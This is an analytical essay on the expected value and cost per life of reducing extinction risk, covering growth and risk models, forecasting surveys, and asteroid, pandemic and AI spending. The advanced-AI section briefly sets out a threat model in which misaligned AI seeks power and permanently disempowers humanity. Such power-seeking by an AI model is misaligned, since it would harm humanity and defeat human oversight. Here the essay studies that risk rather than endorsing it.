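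Exponential growth behaves differently. If value grows faster each century than the risk reduces it, the sum has no limit. Sittler gives a modest example in which the two cancel. With a risk of 10% per century, population has to grow by only 11% per century, and after 1,500 years it would be 4.9 times as large as today. Each of those 15 centuries then contributes equally to the expected total. Halving this century's risk would gain about 0.8 of a century at today's population. (Sittler says 8.3, but his arithmetic leaves out the starting risk of 10%.)

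Thorstad regards unlimited exponential growth as implausible. If world income per person grew from $12,000 at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Wealth is also a poor measure of welfare, since someone a million times richer than his neighbour isn't a million times happier. Cubic growth has a better physical basis, because settlers spreading through space in every direction at a steady speed would fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time.

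### Settling space while something may go wrong

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares two ways a philanthropist could spend $1 million. One is a project to reduce extinction risk, and the other is public health work that would save 333 lives, adding 10,000 years of healthy life. The comparison is based on cubic growth. Tarsney tries to make assumptions that favour public health, to see whether the case for extinction work survives them.

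Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity did nothing for a thousand years except try to survive, it could raise its chance of surviving the millennium by at least one percentage point. A million-dollar grant buys about 20,000 hours of work, two trillionths of the hours humanity will work in that time. If every hour contributes equally, the grant raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney thinks the true figure is much higher, since early spending should achieve more than the average, but he uses the lower one.

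The gain from the grant can also disappear later. Tarsney uses the term "exogenous nullifying events" for anything in the far future that makes it irrelevant whether humanity survived the first thousand years. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to save. Or another civilisation could arise, or arrive from elsewhere, and fill the gap that extinction had left. If these events happen at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that none has happened by year *t* is e^(−λt), and the expected gain is

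*p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars settled by year t) × e^(−λt) dt*

where *p* is the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Year zero is a thousand years from now. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, first through the dense Milky Way and then more slowly through the emptier space beyond it. In a scenario Tarsney calls "Space Opera", the average star supports 300 million people with lives like happy lives today. In "Dyson Spheres", settlers use most of each star's energy to run simulated minds, and the average star supports 10²⁵ lives.

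Tarsney's threshold of about 1.3% per century is the highest rate of nullifying events, λ, at which the extinction grant still comes out ahead in the first scenario. Changes to the other inputs move this threshold little. When value grows with the cube of time and survival falls exponentially, the total varies roughly with 1/λ⁴, so multiplying *p* by 10,000 raises the threshold only about tenfold, to around 13% per century. For the same reason, Thorstad's assumption of slower settlement, which cuts the space settled by a factor of 8,000, lowers the threshold only about 9.5-fold, the fourth root of 8,000.

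Because of the fourth power, low rates strongly affect the average. Suppose the philanthropist thinks there is a 99% chance that the rate is 10% per century and a 1% chance that it is 0.1%. The second possibility contributes about a million times as much to the expected gain as the first. Tarsney concludes that the case for working on the far future is robust for people who maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world it relies on very small probabilities of enormous payoffs.

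Tarsney keeps the rate constant partly for simplicity and partly because doing so makes extinction work look less valuable. He also notes that people a hundred years ago could not have imagined most of the dangers that worry us now, so a decline in today's risks would be weak evidence that total risk will decline. But his constant rate applies only after the first thousand years, so his model allows for a 20% risk this century and a very low one after the year 3000.

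### A time of perils

Many people who think extinction risk is high now also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described civilisations that gain the power to destroy themselves and then either learn to control it and pass through a "time of perils", or perish. The time of perils hypothesis is that extinction risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next period.

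Thorstad puts this into the model by setting the risk at *r* for the first *N* centuries, including this one, and at a much lower *q* for ever after. The future beyond the perils is then worth v(1 − q)/q to those who reach it. A relative cut of *f* in this century's risk is worth

*fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q*

The first term is the value gained during the perils, which can't exceed *fv*. The second is the value gained afterwards, which equals the absolute cut in risk, *f* × *r*, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future.

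Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the perils and 0.01% per century afterwards, and this century's risk is cut by a tenth. The safe future is worth 9,999*v*. If the perils last two centuries, the second term is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999*v*, or 160*v*, and the first adds only 0.04*v*. If they last ten centuries, humanity has about a 13% chance of surviving the nine dangerous centuries after this one, and the cut is worth 27*v*. If they last 50 centuries, the chance of surviving the rest of them falls to about one in 56,000, and the cut is worth 0.1*v*, the same as in the simple model.

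| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares these cases to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and she can expect a long, happy life afterwards, she should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

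A higher present risk can now strengthen the case for action, up to a point. The second term is largest when *r* equals 1/*N*. If the perils last two centuries, a 10% cut becomes more valuable as the risk rises, until the risk reaches 50% per century. If they last ten centuries, the cut is worth most at a risk of 10%, where its value is 39*v*. Doubling the risk to 20% lowers this to 27*v*. The assumed later risk, *q*, matters more than the present risk or the length of the perils, because dividing *q* by ten multiplies the value of the cut by almost ten as long as the perils are short.

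### Twenty combinations of risk and growth

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published two studies that build on this work. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* models risk year by year instead of century by century, and combines four paths for the risk with five paths for value. The risk can stay constant, follow a time of perils, pass through two dangerous periods ("great filters"), or decline exponentially towards a small floor. Value can stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or follow a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially before levelling off at a cap.

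He also varied persistence, the number of years an action keeps the risk down. A law that the next government repeals may last five years, while an asteroid shield might last thousands. In one worked example, the risk is equivalent to 20% over the first century, then drops to 0.01% per year, and the world ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's.

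For a more realistic case, he assumed a relative risk reduction of 0.01%. If the reduction lasts five years, the action is worth the following number of present-day years.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
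| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The smallest figure is about four hours and the largest is 54,600 years, about 100 million times as long. The top-left result matches the simple model, in which five years multiplied by 0.01% is 0.0005 years, or about four hours. A second great filter lowers the value of the action by only about a fifth. Cubic growth raises the value much more when there is a time of perils than when the risk is constant, because people must survive long enough to benefit from it. Under constant risk, logistic growth gives a higher value than cubic growth because it comes early, before extinction becomes likely. The size of that difference depends on the cap, which Muñoz Morán had to choose.

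The longer a reduction in risk lasts, the more it is worth, but each extra year adds less than the one before. With constant risk and value, a reduction that lasts 50 years is worth 47 times as much as one that lasts one year, but extending a reduction from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by less than half. Muñoz Morán suspects that effects rarely last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because someone else would probably have taken a similar step soon.

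The total value stayed finite in all 20 scenarios, even in a universe that never ends. Once the risk settles at a positive level, the chance of surviving shrinks by the same proportion each year. The value of a year may keep growing, but in all five value paths its percentage growth eventually approaches zero. The chance of surviving then falls faster than value rises, so each year's contribution to the total shrinks fast enough for the sum to be finite. Muñoz Morán acknowledges that the proof fails if the risk declines all the way to zero or if value grows exponentially without a cap.

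Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the study, concludes that a tiny credence in one scenario won't overshadow all the others. That is true only in the sense that none of them is infinite. In the table, a credence of one in 100 million in the time of perils with cubic growth contributes as much to the expected value as full confidence in constant risk and constant value. The summary's claim that reducing extinction risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which needs many assumptions, is better supported.

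### Will the risk fall?

Sittler describes two accounts of where extinction risk comes from. In one, a few causes, such as wars and pandemics, create most of the risk. If humanity lasted another thousand centuries, that would be strong evidence that it had dealt with them, so the risk should decline over time. In the other, which he takes from Bostrom, inventing things is like drawing balls from an urn, and some of the balls destroy whoever draws them. If the urn never runs out, each century brings new dangers, however well people have handled the old ones.

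The urn might run out if humanity eventually discovered every important technology, but humanity could go extinct before then. If getting there took 500 inventions, each with an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving them all would be less than 1%. Nick Beckstead has argued that it would be overconfident to put the chance of lasting a billion years below 1%. Sittler replies that lasting that long requires surviving ten million centuries in a row, and that a very low probability no longer seems overconfident when so many conditions must all hold.

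Both points have merit. Assuming that the risk stays constant means being almost certain that humanity will never become safe, which is a strong claim about the distant future. But a permanent drop in risk needs some mechanism to cause it, and writers on extinction have proposed several.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Ord lists virtues such as patience and unity that a whole civilisation could acquire. Thorstad questions how much better values and institutions could reduce the risk. A country with 5% of the world's people bears a twentieth of the immediate harm from extinction, so uniting the world would increase its interest in prevention at most twentyfold, whereas lowering the risk from 20% to 0.01% means dividing it by 2,000. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations have made some governments more patient, but Thorstad thinks voters would reject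 a government much more patient than they are.

**Growing wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that societies will spend more on safety as they grow richer. As people consume more, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research from consumption to safety. In his model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Under a range of conditions, risk first rises and then falls towards zero if society allocates its resources in the best way. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has doubts. Most people who fear extinction blame new technology more than consumption, and safety research can create dangers of its own. For example, Ord thinks the ability to deflect asteroids away from Earth would be more dangerous than the asteroids, because someone could use it to direct them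 towards us. Governments also have little reason to allocate resources in the best way, since each country would prefer the others to pay.

Settling other planets could help humanity survive a catastrophe confined to one of them, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption. But Ord puts natural risks at one in 10,000 for the next century, against one in six for all existential risks, so removing every natural risk would lower the total by less than a thousandth. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine able to control all life on Earth would be unable to defeat a few colonists on Mars. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, but such settlements probably won't exist for many millennia. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would almost certainly be extinct by then.

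**Advanced AI.** Thorstad leaves this argument aside because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. David Bernard takes it up in the second 2023 study for Rethink Priorities. In the version he examines, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) is the main danger now, and a powerful AI that shares human goals is the way to safety. He lists 18 premises that this view may need. Some concern the present danger, such as whether misaligned systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Others concern whether a well-aligned AI could control the other risks, stop later misaligned systems, stay aligned indefinitely and be kept from people who would misuse it. The rest concern the value of the future and the moral view used to judge it.

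Bernard thinks it reasonable to assign a low probability to all the premises being true. As an illustration, if 18 independent premises each had a 50% probability, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038%. That chance would be 0.56% at 75% each and 15% at 90% each. He warns that these numbers should carry little weight. The premises are not independent, since an AI able to deal with engineered pandemics would probably also be better at stopping hostile AI. Some premises may be unnecessary, and there may be other routes to safety.

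Even a small chance of a time of perils accounts for a large share of the total expected value. If there is a 0.56% chance that the perils will last two centuries and the risk will then fall to 0.01%, that chance contributes 0.9*v* to the value of a 10% cut, compared with 0.1*v* from the simple model. The simple model would contribute more only if the chance were below about 0.06%. Thorstad's doubts are good reasons not to assume that the risk will fall, and so not to use the full 160*v* as the estimate, but they don't justify a probability that low.

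### Where the saved probability goes

When an action removes a percentage point of extinction risk, the models above distribute that point among the surviving futures, including vast ones, in proportion to how likely each already was. Some critics reject this step, arguing that preventing extinction soon makes similar, slightly better futures more likely but has almost no effect on the probability of vast ones. In the extreme case, the action only delays the last human's death from 2049 to 2050. They add that the measurable effects of ordinary projects, such as health programmes, fade within decades, so anyone who claims a permanent effect needs to provide evidence for it.

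The usual reply is to imagine many civilisations at our stage of development. Some will have vast futures, and some of those will have come close to extinction along the way. Other, very similar civilisations will have died in the same kind of event, and some of them would have had vast futures too if they had escaped. The critics answer that such civilisations may be so rare that they hardly affect the average.

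If a vast future contains 10¹⁶ lives and an ordinary rescue gains one more century with 10¹⁰ lives, vast futures contribute less than the extra century only if fewer than one rescued world in a million reaches such a future. If the risk stays at 20% per century, a rescued world lasts only five centuries on average, and the critics are right by a huge margin. But if the risk may later fall, the critics need a reason to think that rescued worlds would almost never reach safety.

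A small difference in value between two worlds is not such a reason, because worlds with very different futures can have almost identical pasts. A slight difference in an asteroid's path may determine whether it hits or narrowly misses the Earth, and a miss would leave humanity with the same prospects as if the asteroid had never existed. The critics have a stronger case when the danger comes from people, because a world that narrowly avoids a nuclear war still has the weapons and rivalries that nearly caused it.

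## What it costs to reduce the risk

The formulas so far give the value of a reduction in risk. To work out its cost, an analyst needs two more numbers: the risk before anyone acts, and the share of it that a given sum of money would remove. For natural hazards, researchers can estimate the first number from the geological record, but for dangers that people create, both numbers are judgements.

### The risk from nature

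If humanity can expect to last at least another 87,000 years under natural hazards alone, those hazards carry an extinction risk of at most about 0.11% per century. At that rate, a species would have only about a 10% chance of lasting the 200,000 years that ours has, and at a much higher rate our survival would have been very unlikely. The 0.11% is an upper bound rather than a best guess, because a lower rate would make our survival more likely.

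Our own survival is weaker evidence of low natural risk than it looks, because we could only observe a history in which we survived. The fossil record of other species doesn't have this bias. The average lifespans of mammal species imply an extinction risk of between one in 50,000 and one in 5,000 per century, and the intervals between mass extinctions imply a risk of between one in a million and one in 300,000. Ord's figure of one in 10,000 for all natural risks this century is consistent with these estimates.

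### The risk from technology

Nuclear weapons are about eighty years old and engineered pathogens are younger, so the fossil record can't be used to estimate the risk from either. Analysts rely on people's judgments instead. Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years is the best known, and he offers it only as the right order of magnitude. Aird (2020) collected it in a database with dozens of others, including the medians from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes. Aird warns that the estimates are probably not independent, because many of the people who made them had seen one another's figures. Some were also very casual. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the expected loss from failing to align AI at about 10% of the future's value, and added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

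The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more systematic attempt. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters, and could not reward anyone if humanity went extinct. It instead tested paying bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting the other participants' answers.

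The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Here are their figures for extinction by cause, beside the earlier estimates. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, not just extinction, so they should be somewhat higher.

| Cause | Ord, by 2120 | 2008 conference, by 2100 | Superforecasters, by 2100 |
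|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 17% | 19% | 1% |

The totals differ by a factor of less than 20, but the estimates for engineered pandemics differ by a factor of about 300. The ranking of the causes also differs. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is seven times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. A funder who assumes the same relative cuts in risk and the same costs would choose different projects depending on which column she believes.

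Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because any feedback that might embarrass them was decades away. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

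Neither group is an obviously better guide. Readers commenting on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often work on extinction risk. The experts may therefore overrepresent people who were already alarmed. But superforecasters earned their reputation on short-run questions, and the institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that it found no correlation between short-run accuracy in the tournament and beliefs about extinction.

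The wording of the question may matter more than the choice of people. In a separate survey of the public, the institute's researchers found that asking for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude, equivalent to a drop from 5% to one in twenty million. One of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

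Concern about AI has become more public since then. In September 2026 a leading researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Both men know the technology well, but these are personal judgements, like the ones in the database.

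### Asteroids

Greaves and MacAskill calculated what it costs to reduce the risk from asteroids, pandemics and AI. Their inputs are most reliable for asteroids. NASA began its Spaceguard Survey in 1996 to find asteroids on course to hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million, and astronomers were tracking over 90% of the nearby asteroids at least 1 km across. For asteroids of 10 km or more, they had covered over 99% of the sky.

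Finding an asteroid reduces the risk only if people can act on the warning. Greaves and MacAskill assume, following Newberry, that a 10 km asteroid impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that with enough warning people could cut this chance by a twentieth, by deflecting the asteroid or preparing shelters and food. Under these assumptions, the survey reduced extinction risk by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100 spent.

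This result implies that the survey cut extinction risk by about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in total, since $71 million is 710,000 lots of $100. Dividing that by 1% and then by 5% gives the chance of such an impact before the survey, about one in 1.4 million. The survey covered 99% of the danger, so the remaining chance should be about one in 140 million, close to Ord's figure of one in 150 million for the next hundred years.

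Finding the remaining asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion more. The same steps give a reduction in extinction risk of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ per $100, about 1,800 times less than the original survey achieved, because that survey had already found the asteroids that posed most of the danger at low cost. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, the original survey cost $2,000 per life saved, and the rest of the search would cost about $3.6 million per life. If there are 10¹⁸, the original survey cost about 20 cents per life, close to the 14 cents that Thorstad quotes.

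### Pandemics

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the chance that a pandemic would cause extinction in three ways:

- From the 2008 survey, they took the medians for natural pandemics (0.05%) and engineered ones (2%) as the two ends of a range.
- From a risk assessment of American research on pathogens that could cause pandemics, they took a yearly chance of between 0.002% and 0.1% that an accident would start a global outbreak. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, and multiplied it by four on the assumption that three-quarters of such research happens outside the United States. They then guessed that one outbreak in 10,000 would lead to extinction. This gives between 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁵ per century.
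- From the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks, they extrapolated to events that would kill more than 5 billion people, and assumed that a tenth of these would end in extinction. This gives between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per century.

The highest of these figures is 12,500 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call them rough first guesses and think the true risk could still differ from them by many orders of magnitude.

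For the cost, they started from the World Bank, which estimated that $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The Bank thought this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the price of a century of such protection at $250 billion, allowing for maintenance and occasional upgrades. They assumed that it would cut extinction risk by only 1%, since anyone trying to kill everybody would design a pathogen to defeat the available medicine. Their formula is

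*cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)*

*C* is the $250 billion, *N* is the expected number of extinction-level pandemics per century, *R* is the 1% cut, and *L* is the number of life-years that extinction would prevent, set at 10¹⁶, or roughly ten billion people for a million years. If *N* is 0.0005, the lower end of the survey range, the spending saves 5 × 10¹⁰ life-years at $5 each. At the upper end, a life-year costs 12.5 cents. The laboratory figures give $31 to $1,600 per life-year, and the extrapolation from wars and attacks gives $18 to $50.

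Greaves and MacAskill left out the survey, which they considered flawed, and averaged the other two methods to get a risk of one in 22,000. Spending $250 billion to cut that risk by 1% reduces it by 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100. With 10¹⁴ future lives, each life costs about $5,500, the same as GiveWell's current average for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill found pandemic work slightly less cost-effective than bednets because they used an older bednet figure of $4,000 per life.

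### Advanced AI

Greaves and MacAskill write that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so they chose round numbers they considered cautious. They assumed a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century, while expert estimates mostly lay between 1% and 10%. They also assumed that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives an absolute risk reduction of 0.001 percentage points for the $1 billion, or a probability of 10⁻¹² per $100.

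| Project | Risk this century | Relative cut | Cost | Absolute cut per $100 | Cost per life, if 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey | 1 in 140 million | 5% | $71 million | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | $2,000 |
| Remaining large asteroids | 1 in 15 billion | 5% | $1.2 billion | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | $3.6 million |
| Pandemics | 1 in 22,000 | 1% | $250 billion | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | $5,500 |
| AI | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $1 billion | 10⁻¹² | $1 |

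AI work appears 5,500 times as cost-effective as pandemic work. A factor of 22 comes from the higher risk from AI. The remaining factor of 250 comes from assuming that $1 billion achieves the same relative cut in AI risk as $250 billion achieves in pandemic risk. Greaves and MacAskill argue for a high AI risk but give almost no argument for this second assumption, which accounts for most of the difference.

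Both AI inputs date from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was then the only major foundation that focused on AI risk, and it spent less than $30 million a year on it. Someone who accepts the 10% risk that some researchers now estimate should value the same relative reduction in risk 100 times as highly. But the next $1 billion would probably achieve less than it would have in 2021, because more money has already gone into the work.

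*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, which compares AI safety with preparations for the collapse of electricity supplies, models this effect with logarithmic returns. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the total already spent, which the paper puts at $3 billion for AI safety. An extra $1 billion achieves about eight times as much after $100 million of earlier spending as after $3 billion, and about 25 times as much as after $10 billion. If earlier spending rose from $100 million to $10 billion while the risk rose a hundredfold, the extra billion would therefore be only about four times as valuable as before. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure that their case would survive if the world already spent 10% of its income on such projects.

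### Correcting the pandemic estimate for other risks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiply the cut in pandemic risk by 10¹⁶ life-years, as though humanity would be safe for a million years once it had escaped the pandemic. Thorstad objects that other dangers would remain. He divides the total risk per century, *r*, into biological risk, *b*, and everything else, which is the background risk. Ten billion people live 10¹² life-years per century, so the simple model with a constant *r* gives an expected future of almost exactly

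*10¹² × (1 − r)/r = 10¹² × (1/r − 1)*

If *r* is 20%, that comes to 4 × 10¹², which is 2,500 times less than 10¹⁶. A 1% relative cut in biological risk lowers the total from *r* to *r* − 0.01*b*. If the cut lasts in every century, the gain is the difference between the two values of the expression above:

*10¹² × [1/(r − 0.01b) − 1/r] = 10¹² × 0.01b/(r(r − 0.01b))*

Since 0.01*b* is tiny, the bottom of the fraction is close to *r*². The second factor of *r* appears because a risky world doesn't last long enough to use the protection in many later centuries. Thorstad also considers a cut that lasts only for this century, for which the simple model's formula for an absolute cut, *fv/r*, gives

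*10¹² × 0.01b/r*

One number in Thorstad's tables needs correcting first. For the survey-based estimate, he gives the lower end of *N* as 0.005. With that input the original formula gives an upper cost of $0.50 per life-year, but his table prints $5.00. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper the number is 0.0005, which does give $5.00. Thorstad seems to have dropped a zero when he copied it, and he then used the wrong value in his own calculations. His upper costs for this model are therefore ten times too low, so the correction strengthens his argument. The table below uses the original inputs, rounded, and limits *b* to 1% where the total risk is 1%. (Thorstad states this limit too, but in one place he prints $13, which ignores it, instead of $25.)

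| Cost per life-year | Original | Cut lasts for ever, r = 20% | Cut lasts for ever, r = 1% | This century only, r = 20% | This century only, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | $0.13–$5 | $50–$2,000 | $0.25–$5 | $250–$10,000 | $25–$500 |
| Laboratory research | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $31–$1,600 | $62,500–$3.1 million | $3,100–$156,000 |
| Wars and attacks | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $18–$50 | $36,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

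The third column of costs almost exactly matches the original, but only by coincidence. At a risk of 1%, 1/*r*² is 10,000, which is also the number of centuries in the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

Thorstad reads their calculation as cutting risk in every century, but the $250 billion buys only one century of protection. If protection for each later century had to be bought separately, the last two columns would be the fair comparison. The 10¹⁶ life-years would then become 10¹²/*r*, so every cost would rise 2,000-fold when the total risk is 20% and 100-fold when it is 1%. (The top of the survey range would rise a little more at 1%, because of the limit on *b*.) Only the most alarming survey figure, combined with the lower total risk, would then beat Thorstad's benchmark of $100 per life-year for bednets.

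His correction assumes that the risk is constant, which anyone who believes we are in a time of perils would dispute. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% per century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth about 8,000 centuries of life at the present scale, or 8 × 10¹⁵ life-years, and the cost per life-year is only a quarter higher than the original estimate. Leaving out the background risk therefore amounts to assuming that humanity will soon be safe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie never argue for that assumption, and a reader might not notice that their table depends on it.

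Thorstad makes another objection that applies to most estimates of this kind. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate *N* and *L* separately and multiply them, although a world with a high risk of pandemics is also likely to have a shorter future. For example, two cases might be equally likely. In one, the total risk is 20% per century and the biological risk is 2%, so surviving this century is worth 5 × 10¹² life-years. In the other, the risks are 0.1% and 0.05%, and survival is worth 10¹⁵. Multiplying the average biological risk by the average future gives an expected loss of 5.2 × 10¹² life-years, because it combines the high risk of the first case with the long future of the second. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives 3 × 10¹¹, which is 17 times less.

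### Effects that nobody has measured

The costs in these estimates are mostly real prices, and the frequency of asteroid impacts comes from observation. But the reductions in extinction risk, 5% for asteroids and 1% each for pandemics and AI, are all assumed. An error in any of them causes a proportional error in the result.

The US government expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017 alone, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no quantitative assessment of how much such spending had reduced the chance of a biological attack or even a natural pandemic. The World Bank's 20% figure for ordinary pandemics is a projection, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1% figure extrapolates further, to a kind of event that has never happened. They deliberately chose a low figure, and it may well be too low, but no study of ordinary outbreaks could show this.

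Some projects may also cost much less. Health systems are an expensive way to prevent deliberate attacks. In 2017 the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. If a stronger treaty body costing $100 million a year also cut the risk by 1%, which is as much a guess as the other reductions, a century of it would cost $10 billion, and every cost per life-year in the table would fall by a factor of 25.

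Spending can also increase the risk. In the estimate based on laboratory research, all the danger comes from experiments scientists do partly to prepare for natural pandemics. A biosecurity programme that made each experiment 1% less likely to end in extinction would still raise the total risk if it also paid for enough new experiments to increase their number by more than about 1%. The formula *C* ÷ (*N* × *L* × *R*) can represent this only with a negative *R*, and none of the three published estimates includes that possibility.

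Even a moderate chance that a project will increase the risk greatly raises the cost per life saved. If a project has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 1% and a 40% chance of raising it by 1%, the expected cut is 0.2%, and each life costs five times as much to save as it would if the project were sure to work. At even odds, the expected benefit is zero, however many future lives the calculation includes.

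Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore recommend funding research on the risks first, rather than committing large sums on unreliable evidence. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such research could be one of the best ways to help the far future even if no existing project is good enough. Its value depends on whether the results are informative and whether governments and donors act on them. With better telescopes, a funder could learn almost exactly how much asteroid risk is left. No comparable instrument exists for engineered pandemics or AI, where both the uncertainty and the estimated benefits are much larger.

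## Extinction compared with catastrophes that leave survivors

The cost estimates so far include only extinction. The same money could help to prevent wars, famines or pandemics that would kill a tenth or a half of humanity and leave survivors. Forecasters think such disasters are several times more likely than extinction, so anyone who puts extinction first needs a reason to think that each of them would do far less harm. The usual reason is the recovery assumption, which holds that population and civilisation eventually return to their earlier path after any catastrophe short of extinction. If they do, a disaster that kills half of humanity leads to a few bad centuries in a very long future, but if they don't, it could halve the number of people who ever live.

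In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) check this assumption against economists' models of family size. They accept the total view and the premise that most lives lie in the far future, and dispute only the demography.

### The long-term value ratio

Alexandrie and Eden define the long-term value ratio of a catastrophe as

*percentage of all future lives it would cost ÷ percentage of present lives it would cost*

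One way to compare catastrophes is to divide the expected share of future lives lost by the share of present people killed. Extinction kills everyone alive and prevents all future lives, so its ratio is exactly 1, however large the future is. A pandemic that killed 20% of the world's people and left the population permanently 5% smaller would have a ratio of 0.25. If it left the population permanently 40% smaller, the ratio would be 2. Parfit's war that kills 99% of people has a ratio of about 0.1 if the survivors have a 90% chance of recovering completely and a 10% chance of having no future.

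The ratio can be used to rank projects by how much good an extra dollar does if we assume that governments divide their safety budgets to save as many present lives as possible in expectation. The last dollar then saves the same expected number of present lives whichever risk it goes to. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity kills a tenth as many people alive now as extinction would, so the last dollar spent on it must lower its probability by ten times as much. A small donor who cares about every generation multiplies that reduction by the share of the future that the catastrophe would destroy. If the catastrophe would leave all later generations 10% smaller, the two factors of ten cancel and the dollar does as much good as it would against extinction. If the population would recover until the long-run loss was only 1%, the dollar does a tenth as much good.

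This method uses governments' choices in place of estimates of probability and cost, so it is only as reliable as those choices. The Biological Weapons Convention's support office has three people, which is one reason to doubt them. If governments neglect the worst risks even when counting only people alive today, the next dollar spent on those risks achieves more than the model implies, and extinction work has an advantage that the ratio leaves out.

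### Three models of what survivors do

If a pandemic killed half of humanity but left every farm, factory and road intact, each survivor would have twice as much land and machinery to work with, so wages and average wealth would rise. The Black Death seems to have had a similar effect, raising living standards for ordinary people in late medieval Europe. Whether the population recovers depends on how greater wealth changes the number of children survivors have, and the three models give different answers.

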